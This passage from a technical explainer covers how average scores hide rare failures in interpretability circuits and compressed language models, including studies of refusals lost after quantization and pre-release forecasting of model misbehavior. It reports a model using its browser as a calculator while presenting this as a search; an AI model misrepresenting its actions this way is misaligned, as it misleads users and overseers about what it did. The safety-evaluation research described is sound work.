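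The worst cases for greater-than are mostly harmless. They occur when the clean prompt has a late year, such as 1694, and the replacement has an early one, such as 1601. Five endings are right for the first and 98 for the second. If a model spread its probability evenly over the right endings, the divergence between the two distributions would be ln(98/5), or about 3 nats. Yet the circuit and the original model had the same top choice in all ten of the worst mixed pairs. With matched pairs, the top choice sometimes changed, for example from 1530 to 1521 for an event that began in 1520, but both answers are correct.

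Some of the outputs listed for mixed pairs don't fit their reported divergences. In two of the ten worst IOI pairs, the circuit's top choice is the right name, but the divergence is over 13 nats. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit's top choice must have a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. This limits the divergence to about 11 nats when the original model is nearly certain of the same name. The matched pairs don't have this problem, which is another reason to give them more weight.

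### How many samples limit a high percentile

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many pairs a researcher has to test. Suppose the goal is an upper limit on the true 99th percentile. The 99th percentile of a sample could be too low by chance, so their rule uses a slightly higher value. It sorts n independent samples from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

k = (p + ε)n, rounded up,

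where p is 0.99 and ε is a safety margin.

This value is too low only if at least k of the samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so the number that do, Y, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The limit therefore holds with probability:

P(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y ~ Binomial(n, p).

With a margin of 0.005, 1,049 samples are enough for 95% confidence. Then k is 1,044, so the limit is the sixth-highest sampled value. About ten values should lie above the true percentile, and the limit is too low only if fewer than six do.

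Two simpler formulas require more samples for the same result. Hoeffding's inequality gives a confidence of at least 1 − e^(−2nε²) and requires 59,915 samples. The Chernoff bound replaces 2ε² with the two-outcome KL divergence between p + ε and p, and requires 1,937.

The rule works for any distribution, but the samples must be independent. The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. The researchers suggest treating them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with the same margin. At the 99.9th percentile, even the highest of 1,000 independent values would be a valid limit only 63% of the time, since 1 − 0.999^1000 is 0.63.

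No number of samples can set an upper limit on the maximum this way. If a researcher uses the highest value in the sample as the limit, it takes about 3/(1 − p) samples to be 95% confident that the limit covers at least a fraction p of pairs. Covering all but one pair in a million therefore takes about three million samples, and the limit would still apply only to the kinds of prompt in the sample.

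### How the test affects the score

Mixing the pairs made the IOI circuit's mean divergence almost nine times as large. Miller and colleagues studied such effects more widely, comparing seven earlier studies of how models carry out tasks, and found that no two replaced activations in the same way.

For IOI, they divided the circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names by the original model's. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the difference between two logits is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. A result of 100% means the circuit favors the right name as strongly as the original model does.

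Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. The score fell when they took activations from one replacement prompt instead of averaging over many, and when they replaced activations at every token instead of only at those specified in the circuit's definition.

The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the original model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the averages gives 2.25/2.5, or 90%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. On the IOI prompts, averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score.

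Scores also varied from prompt to prompt, even with the same method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from scores far above and far below it.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct way to replace a connection's value, because the choice of replacement partly defines the task. Their example is a tiny model that researchers built from a known program instead of training it. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting that connection to zero removes the positions and breaks the model, so the connection seems to belong in the circuit. But replacing its value with the one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the connection seems unnecessary. Similarly, a test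 of IOI that changes only the names can't show how the model predicts that a name comes next.

### When a bad score is an artifact

Dividing by the original model's result causes another problem, which Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, analyze. They measure how much the output changes when the clean prompt takes the place of the replacement prompt, both in the original model and in the circuit. Unfaithfulness is then:

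|1 − (change in the circuit / change in the original model)|.

If the change in the original model is close to zero, even a small error makes unfaithfulness very large. For example, if the change is 0.01 in the original model and 0.21 in the circuit, the error is only 0.2, but unfaithfulness is 20. On another prompt, the changes might be 0.8 and 0.4. The error is then twice as large, but unfaithfulness is only 0.5.

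This happened in the experiments on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. Prompts with extreme unfaithfulness usually had a change close to zero in the original model. The error before division tended to be larger on prompts with larger changes. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt didn't remove the extreme scores, so they weren't caused by averaging over different prompts. On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but reached about 80 for a larger circuit.

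Wu and colleagues conclude that this variation is largely benign. Their explanation fits scores of tens of thousands of percent well, but it doesn't explain the high KL divergences on the worst IOI pairs, because KL divergence isn't divided by the original model's result. They also find that minor connections make up a larger share of the total when the change is small, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out relatively more on those prompts, even if the absolute error is small. A small error can still change the answer when the original model gives two answers nearly equal probability.

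### The original model's mistakes

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of a good average hiding a rare failure. It tests whether circuits reproduce the original model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. On 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 884 times. Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 for average faithfulness. It made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong.

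Because the model's mistakes are rare, the circuit still agreed with the model on 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gave the right name would agree slightly more often, on 99.1%, while reproducing none of the mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts. They added 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the circuit and tested it on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The share of mistakes that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Overall agreement improved by only 31 prompts, or 0.12 percentage points, so a researcher watching the average would hardly have noticed the change. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit reproduced at most 41% of the mistakes.

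The object in the sentence can also affect which name the model chooses, through the added heads. The researchers replaced the information these heads carried about the object, such as a bone, with information about a snack. This restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases where the larger circuit had newly reproduced a mistake. The result supports the suspicion that components outside the original circuit respond to the object, although it doesn't show that they respond to romantic objects in particular.

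Mistakes are often close calls, so a circuit might fail to reproduce them because any small disturbance changes the answer. To check this, the researchers compared mistakes with correct answers that were equally close calls. Most of the gap disappeared for some multiple-choice science questions, but it remained for IOI. The size of the gap also depends on the replacement method. With activations from single replacement prompts instead of averages, the IOI circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes and 91.2% of the correct answers.

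Weighting mistakes more heavily in the search for a circuit helped only partly. In one automated search, giving them half of the total weight raised the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

A researcher who chooses between two circuits by their average faithfulness can also pick the worse one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size that the same method found for the same task. In one group of wrongly ranked pairs, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse on new prompts.

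### Different wordings of the same task

A circuit that works on one version of a task may fail on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 versions of four tasks by changing details such as word order or the number of people. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing only if it scored lower than the tested version's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

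In 43 of 136 pairs of task versions across three models, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7, neither did. One task lists eight objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions whose answer is the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions whose answer is the eighth.

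Testing on a mixture of versions doesn't solve the problem, because one circuit can combine several mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found using an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so a high score on both tasks didn't mean the model used the same method for both.

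The search for a circuit usually averages each connection's importance over all the prompts. Rai and colleagues point out that the search may therefore only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use. SAE training can neglect rare features for a similar reason.

They propose grouping the prompts by which connections matter most and finding a circuit for each group. This completely separated different tasks, and also separated the versions in the seven pairs where neither version's circuit worked on the other version. For the remaining pairs, the circuits it found weren't consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

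Wu and colleagues also found that the circuit for a task depends on how the task is worded. On a subject-verb agreement task, circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups that shared almost no connections. Because a task can be worded in an unlimited number of ways, they argue that finding a complete circuit for it may be impossible. Low overlap alone is weak evidence for this, because other researchers have found that several circuits with few shared connections can support the same task. The circuits' failures on new versions of the task are stronger evidence because they show how the circuits behave.

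### Proving agreement over a whole region

A test on samples can't rule out failures between them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software that proves properties of neural networks to do this for small image models. They start with a few images and include every input in which no pixel value differs from one of these images by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee is that, for every input z in this region:

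|original model's output on z − circuit's output on z| ≤ δ,

where δ is the tolerance and the components outside the circuit have fixed activations.

To prove this, they join the original model and the circuit into a single network that gives the same input to both. The software calculates limits on how far apart the two outputs can be anywhere in the region. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the software can prove that the difference stays within the tolerance.

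They compared this with an ordinary search that checked the tolerance only on the sampled images:

| Image task | Components in the network | Average size, ordinary search | Ordinary circuits that met the guarantee | Average size, proved circuits | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
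| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Most circuits from the ordinary search exceeded the tolerance on some input close to the images they had passed on. The proved circuits always stayed within it, because their search accepted only circuits that did, and they were only slightly larger. But an ordinary search took less than a second.

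The guarantee is narrow because each proof covers only inputs close to three images, and for handwritten digits a pixel value could change by at most 0.01. When the researchers raised this limit to 0.05, the average proved circuit needed 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it hardly simplified the network. The tolerance for digits was also generous, since the correct digit's logit could change by up to 2. A change that large can alter the ratio between two digits' probabilities about sevenfold, which may be enough to change the answer. A stricter version of the method guarantees that the correct digit stays ahead of its closest rival.

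A circuit may pass with one set of replacement activations and fail with another. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit stays within the tolerance for every set of replacements that inputs in a chosen region could produce. Only 58% of the digit circuits found by setting activations outside the circuit to zero met this guarantee.

These networks are all far smaller than language models. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and GPT-2 Small has about 12,000 times as many. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based methods still work only on small models. Attention layers are a particular obstacle, and according to *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), methods that give exact answers scale poorly to them.

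*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks whether a small circuit, rather than a whole language model, makes the same decision as a simple program on every input in a domain that the researcher specifies. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside that domain. For example, a proof for every IOI prompt with the eight standard objects would rule out hidden failures with any of those objects, such as a kiss or a necklace, but not with a ninth object.

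## How divergence becomes changed answers in compressed models

Compression is a good way to study how an average score relates to behavior, because researchers know the original model exactly and can compress it by increasing amounts to see how behavior changes as the divergence grows. With an SAE or a circuit, it is hard to change the size of the error without also changing the explanation. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, for example by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8, 4 or 3. Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers.

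The chat models that people run on laptops and phones are usually compressed, 4-bit versions of the ones developers tested. For compressed models, average divergence is a good guide to how many token choices have changed, but not to which ones. Some compressed models with nearly the same average loss as the original refuse noticeably more or fewer harmful requests, while others show no clear change.

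### Steady accuracy and changed answers

Developers have mostly judged compressed models by their accuracy on standard tests. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed that this can miss many changed answers. They applied six quantization methods to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and gave them seven tests. Accuracy changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They called these changes flips and did not count changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have added 20–40% to the total on multiple-choice tests.

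The gains and losses nearly balance because wrong answers change more often than right ones, even though a changed wrong answer to a four-option question has only about a one-in-three chance of becoming right, while a changed right answer always becomes wrong. Wrong answers change more often because the model's first choice has a smaller lead in probability over its second, so small compression errors can reverse the two more easily. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 2 70B's average lead was 0.76 when it was right but only 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

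Suppose a model with those rates of change originally gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. Compression changes 30 of the right answers and 53 of the wrong ones. If two in five of the changed wrong answers become right, the model loses 30 correct answers and gains 21. Its accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, although 5.1% of its answers have flipped between right and wrong.

Changes can cancel in the same way in perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. Dutta and colleagues plotted how quantization changed the log probability of each token in a Wikipedia text, and the changes looked like random noise, about as often up as down. Such noise has almost no effect on the average, however large it is. KL divergence can't cancel across positions, and on MMLU its rank correlation with flips was 0.98. Copies with a higher divergence therefore nearly always had more flips,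 but a rank correlation can't be used to predict how many flips a given divergence will produce.

### Why flips grow with the square root of KL divergence

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out this relation from 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration were three ways of quantizing weights, three ways of pruning them, removing layers, adding random noise, and quantizing the stored results of attention. The test texts included mathematics problems, exam questions and Wikipedia articles. Felicio used teacher forcing and counted a flip wherever the copy's most probable token differed from the original's, whether or not either token was correct.

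For a given model and text, the share of flips grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, suppose only two tokens are plausible at some position, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If compression lowers the log of their ratio by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.0012 nats. If it lowers the log ratio by 0.2, the divergence is 0.0049 nats, about four times as much. KL divergence is a smooth function with its minimum where the two models agree, so it grows roughly with the square of a small change.

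Doubling the shift quadruples the divergence but only about doubles the number of flips. A shift of 0.1 toward the second token causes a flip only where the first token's lead was smaller than 0.1. A shift of 0.2 causes a flip wherever the lead was smaller than 0.2, which is true at about twice as many positions.

If the relation were exact, flips would grow as the square root of KL divergence, a power of 0.5. The average measured power ranged from 0.48 on Wikipedia articles to 0.53 on mathematics problems. The relation held for divergences between about 0.001 and 0.25 nats, which covers models quantized to 5–8 bits and most 4-bit models. It failed for 2-bit models because at least 94% of their top choices had already flipped, so the share could hardly increase further.

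A large reduction in KL divergence can come with only a modest improvement in behavior. Google trained some versions of its Gemma 3 models to tolerate 4-bit rounding. After rounding, these versions had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence of the rounded ordinary models, but 55% to 77% as many flips.

The kind of alteration made surprisingly little difference. On average, each of the nine kinds stayed within 5.5% of the curve that the others followed for the same model and text. Only removing layers clearly departed from it, causing about 5% fewer flips than expected.

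### The same divergence on different text

The curve changes from one text to another, because researchers average KL divergence over all positions before anyone takes its square root. Felicio measures the effect with the Jensen factor:

Jensen factor = (average of the square roots of KL at each position) / (square root of the average KL).

The name comes from Jensen's inequality, which implies that this ratio can't exceed 1. It equals 1 when every position has the same divergence and falls as the divergence concentrates at fewer positions. The table compares two texts of 100 tokens with the same average divergence. The expected flips are calculated by assuming that the share of flips is about half the average of the square roots, which is typical of Felicio's measurements.

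| | Evenly spread divergence | Concentrated divergence |
|---|---|---|
| KL at each position | 0.01 nats at all 100 | 0.0625 nats at 16, zero at 84 |
| Average KL | 0.01 nats | 0.01 nats |
| Square root of the average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average of the square roots | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Jensen factor | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Expected flips | 5% | 2% |

Real texts differ almost this much. The median Jensen factor was 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and 0.75 on Wikipedia articles. In a worked solution, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, whereas uncertainty in an ordinary article is spread over more tokens. An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats therefore corresponds to flips at just under 2% of positions in GSM8K solutions and about 4.6% in Wikipedia articles.

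The Jensen factor is 0.75 both for a typical Wikipedia article and in the earlier example with ten severe changes in 100,000 positions, so it isn't a test for rare, severe changes.

Felicio also checked how often these differences would mislead someone choosing between two compressed models. The test compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. A pair was misordered if the copy with more flips had the lower divergence.

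| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL divergence | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

The first row is strong evidence in favor of averages. If a researcher compresses one model in several ways and tests every copy on the same text, the copy with the lowest average KL divergence almost always has the fewest flips. Comparing figures from different reports is risky because the reports often use different models and texts.

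### Total variation as a count of changed choices

Total variation avoids most of this problem because it grows in direct proportion to a small shift, as flips do. Its average over a text was also close to the flip rate. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means about 3% of top choices have changed.

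A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and the log ratios between them are evenly spread, with a fraction ρ of positions per nat. Compression shifts each log ratio by a small amount δ, half the time toward the second token. A flip occurs where the first token led by less than δ and the shift was toward the second, which happens at a fraction ρδ/2 of positions.

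At any one position, total variation is about p(1 − p)δ, where p is the first token's probability. Because p(1 − p) is the rate at which p rises with the log ratio, integrating it over all log ratios from zero upward gives 1/2, the total rise in p from 1/2 to 1. Average total variation is therefore ρδ/2, the same as the share of flips.

Real text differs from this case in two ways that largely offset each other. The top two tokens have similar probabilities more often than an even spread would imply, which raises the number of flips. Other tokens also change in probability, which raises total variation without causing many flips. The ratio was 1.00 on the mathematics problems and 1.21 on Wikipedia articles.

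Felicio can prove only a much weaker claim. The top choice can change only if total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the "The door is" example, the gap between "open" and "closed" is 0.3, so a flip requires a total variation of at least 0.15, but it was 0.1. This rule gives an upper limit on the flip rate of a whole text, but a typical copy had only 16% as many flips as the limit allows.

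The near-match depends on the alteration raising probabilities about as often as it lowers them, as random noise would. Felicio found that compression mostly does this. Fine-tuning may not, because it is meant to push a model toward particular answers, and reinforcement learning can concentrate its changes at a few positions. Researchers would need to test the ratio again on models trained in these ways before relying on it.

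Felicio made predictions before testing two new sets of data. On computer code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models. The predictions for KL divergence were less accurate, and in every model at least one kind of alteration fell more than 5.5% from the shared curve. The other test used three new models, including copies compressed with widely used software, and the ratio stayed in the expected range for 37 of the 38 copies. For one of the models, however, the median ratio on code was 0.91, below the range Felicio had predicted.

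Some systems generate text faster by having a smaller or compressed model draft several tokens and keeping those that match the original model's top choices. Total variation also predicted the share of tokens kept better than KL divergence did. Its average error was 1.1–2.4%, while KL divergence's was 2.5–5.1% on mathematics problems and about 18–22% on code.

### Flips with different consequences

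Two models can have the same number of flips and very different abilities. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B with the same KL divergence on GSM8K (0.10 nats) and nearly the same flip rate. Accuracy fell by 33.3 percentage points in the copy made with magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. It rose by 4.8 points in the copy made with Wanda, which also considers the size of the signals each weight multiplies.

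A flip rate counts a change from "so" to "thus" the same as a change from one digit to another. It also comes from teacher forcing, so it doesn't measure whether the model recovers from a changed token or, as in the earlier swapping experiments, reaches a different result.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares an original reasoning model with a 3-bit copy and shows a change that affects some kinds of token much more than others. KL divergence was highest where the copy wrote words of hesitation and lowest where it wrote mathematics. The ratio of high-divergence to low-divergence tokens was 0.57 in the original's reasoning and 1.15 in the copy's. Words of hesitation made up more of the copy's answer, even though its choices within the calculations had barely changed.

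Nor does a flip rate cover changes below the top choice, such as the earlier harmful answer that became a thousand times more likely.

### Refusals after compression

Studies of whether compressed models still refuse harmful requests disagree. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models and collected about 322,000 answers. In seven of the nine, 4-bit quantization lowered or did not change the success rate of harmful requests. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They concluded that ordinary quantization is usually neutral for safety.

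Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, studied 45 compressed copies of six models and reached a less reassuring conclusion. In nine copies, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. Kadadekar measured quality by coherence and similarity to reference answers, rather than by perplexity or KL divergence. Seven of the nine copies came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular methods of 4-bit quantization. Prasad and Pal also used AWQ, so the method can't fully explain the disagreement.

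Some of the reported losses may come from the way researchers count refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A common method looks for phrases such as "I can't" near the start of an answer. It missed refusals from one model family because the phrases contained curly apostrophes, and it missed other refusals that came after a long introduction.

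Even after Abbas and colleagues fixed these problems, the phrase detector showed refusals falling by 4.7 percentage points at 4 bits. When they corrected the estimate with human labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. A small model can fail to refuse without giving useful help, so a fall in refusals doesn't always mean an equal rise in harm. This may also apply to some of Kadadekar's results, since the largest losses were in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

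Removing whole layers had a more consistent effect in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), where every family of small models refused fewer unsafe requests after pruning. Refusal rates ranged from 66% to 97% across the families before pruning and from 29% to 51% afterward. Retraining could restore the refusals if it included safety examples, but it also restored the Qwen model's tendency to refuse harmless requests, 51% of which it had refused before pruning.

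Two studies measured refusals alongside average prediction error. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights of 11 models unchanged and quantized the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. They then counted the requests that each model refused before quantization but complied with afterward.

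With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3%, or about 0.03 nats of loss, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0 with a 3-bit cache, a sign of severe damage, but the model complied with only 1.7% of the requests it had previously refused. In other models, the two measures got worse together. Two people labeled 200 answers without knowing which model or precision produced them, and their labels changed the estimated share of refusals lost by less than one percentage point in each of the four conditions checked.

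Xu and colleagues think refusals are vulnerable because they depend on a few directions in the activations, while perplexity averages over everything the activations represent. One of their experiments supports the idea that a small part of a model can have a large effect. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals. When they kept the cache for the first two layers at full precision, it lost only 1.9%.

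In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and registered the main tests in advance. To estimate the general damage from quantization, Kaya measured the rise in loss on the original model's own answers to 200 harmless requests. The safety tests used jailbreaks, as well as harmful requests for which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer and let the model continue.

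| Model at 4 bits | Rise in loss | Change in compliance with jailbreaks | Change in harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.038 nats | −10.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.144 nats | −2.3 points | +6.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.138 nats | +3.8 points | −1.6 points |

Only the 10.3-point fall and the 6.2-point rise were statistically significant. The model with the smallest rise in loss had the largest change in behavior, while one with a much larger rise showed no clear change. Llama also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance wasn't a real gain in safety. The 6.2-point rise for Qwen2.5-3B comes from an automated judge that missed many harmful answers. Based on human labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.

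Kaya then tested whether any change of the same size would have had these effects. Quantization adds a rounding error to each weight. Kaya made six other copies of each affected model, either by shuffling these errors within small groups of weights or by replacing them with random noise of the same size. Compliance rose in some copies and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the actual errors moved the estimates in the opposite direction from quantization. The effects therefore depended on the pattern of the rounding errors, not just their size.

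A Llama copy with half the usual rounding error gave the clearest example of behavior changing despite a small rise in average loss. Its loss rose by 0.005 nats, which an ordinary check would probably miss, but its rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points. Compared with the copy that had the usual error, the rise in loss was about an eighth as large, while the change in compliance was still more than half as large. This pattern resembles the square-root relation.

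Nothing Kaya measured could predict which copies would change, including movement along the activation direction that controls refusal, which is the kind of explanation Xu and colleagues propose. The 4-bit copies moved along this direction as expected, but so did several copies whose behavior stayed the same. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, caused no significant change in either affected model. Kadadekar also found only small changes in refusal with Q4_K_M, although one of the six copies still failed the study's overall safety check.

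The labels on individual answers are unstable even when compression does almost no damage. Kaya's 8-bit copies had nearly the same loss as the originals, but the judge changed its verdict on 3–10% of the harmful requests with a supplied opening. As with the flips on MMLU, the changes went in both directions, and the overall rate of harmful answers hardly changed. A changed answer to one request is therefore weak evidence that compression has made a model less safe in general, although it matters to someone who cares about that request. Kaya recommends comparing each compressed copy with its original on the same prompts, and also testing an 8-bit copy to see how many answers change even when compression does little damage.

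## Estimating how often a rare behavior occurs

Researchers can measure a particular behavior directly instead of inferring it from average loss. They choose prompts where the behavior could occur, sample many answers to each prompt from the original and altered models, check every answer for the behavior, and compare how often it occurs in the two models on each prompt. Measuring a rare behavior this way can take many thousands of answers. Two statistical methods, importance sampling and extreme-value forecasting, can greatly reduce that number, but both can miss kinds of failure that never occur during the test.

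### Testing both models on the same prompts

Both models should answer the same prompts, because the rate of a behavior can vary far more between prompts than between two versions of a model. The researcher should also look at each prompt separately, since an average rate can hide changes just as an average loss can. Suppose a test has 100 harmful requests. The original model complies only with the first request, 20% of the time, and the altered model complies only with the second, also 20% of the time. Both models have the same average compliance rate of 0.2%.

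Testing many prompts separately produces false alarms. If a researcher tests 300 prompts and flags every difference that would occur by chance at most 5% of the time, they will flag about 15 prompts even if the alteration changed nothing. Sampling new answers to those prompts will show which differences are real.

The most efficient way to estimate the average rate over a large population of prompts is to sample one answer to each of many prompts, because a second answer to the same prompt adds less information than an answer to a new one. Estimating the elicitation probability of a single prompt, however, takes many answers to that prompt.

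*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-scale version of prompt-matched testing that OpenAI uses before it releases models. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model then judges the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same judge examines real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can check their forecasts. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models.

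OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often a behavior would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues predicted that the model would use its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

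Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They were more useful for behaviors that had changed. Across all the releases studied, when a rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

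### How many answers to sample

If a behavior has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the rate when a test finds nothing. After 1,000 answers without a harmful one, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

| True rate | Chance of seeing nothing in 1,000 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case |
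|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 3,000,000 |

Comparing how often two models show a rare behavior takes more answers than seeing the behavior once. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and the altered model twice. A researcher needs about 23,500 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the altered model's rate were ten in 1,000, roughly 1,000 answers from each would be enough. A test of that size can therefore detect a tenfold increase but would probably miss a doubling.

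### Harmful answers after thousands of samples

Many safety tests sample only one answer to each query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much this misses by giving five chat models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard collection, without using jailbreaks. Each model answered each request once greedily, always choosing the most probable token, and then 10,000 times by sampling from its probabilities. A small model trained for the purpose judged whether each answer was harmful.

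| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the increase from 1.6% to 74.0% means that about 227 of the 313 queries got a harmless greedy answer but at least one harmful sampled answer. The ranking of models also changed with the number of samples. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on greedy answers. With few samples per query, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen, but with 1,000 samples it gave them to more. A researcher who compares an original and an altered model using one answer per query could therefore misjudge which is safer.

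A query counts toward the 74.0% figure if just one answer in 10,000 is harmful, so the figure doesn't mean that Llama usually complies with these requests. This low threshold also makes the figure sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, a query with no harmful answers would still have a 63% chance of counting.

The result for Olmo suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. Even if the judge flagged every one of those Olmo answers by mistake, an error rate of about one in 50,000 would produce the 17.9%. At that rate, mistakes could explain only a small part of Llama's 74.0%, unless the judge was much less accurate on Llama's answers.

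### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, and most of them are harmless. Importance sampling instead takes answers from a proposal, a version of the model that is more prone to the behavior, and corrects for the difference. If x₁ to xₖ are answers from the proposal, then:

estimated rate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ) / k, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

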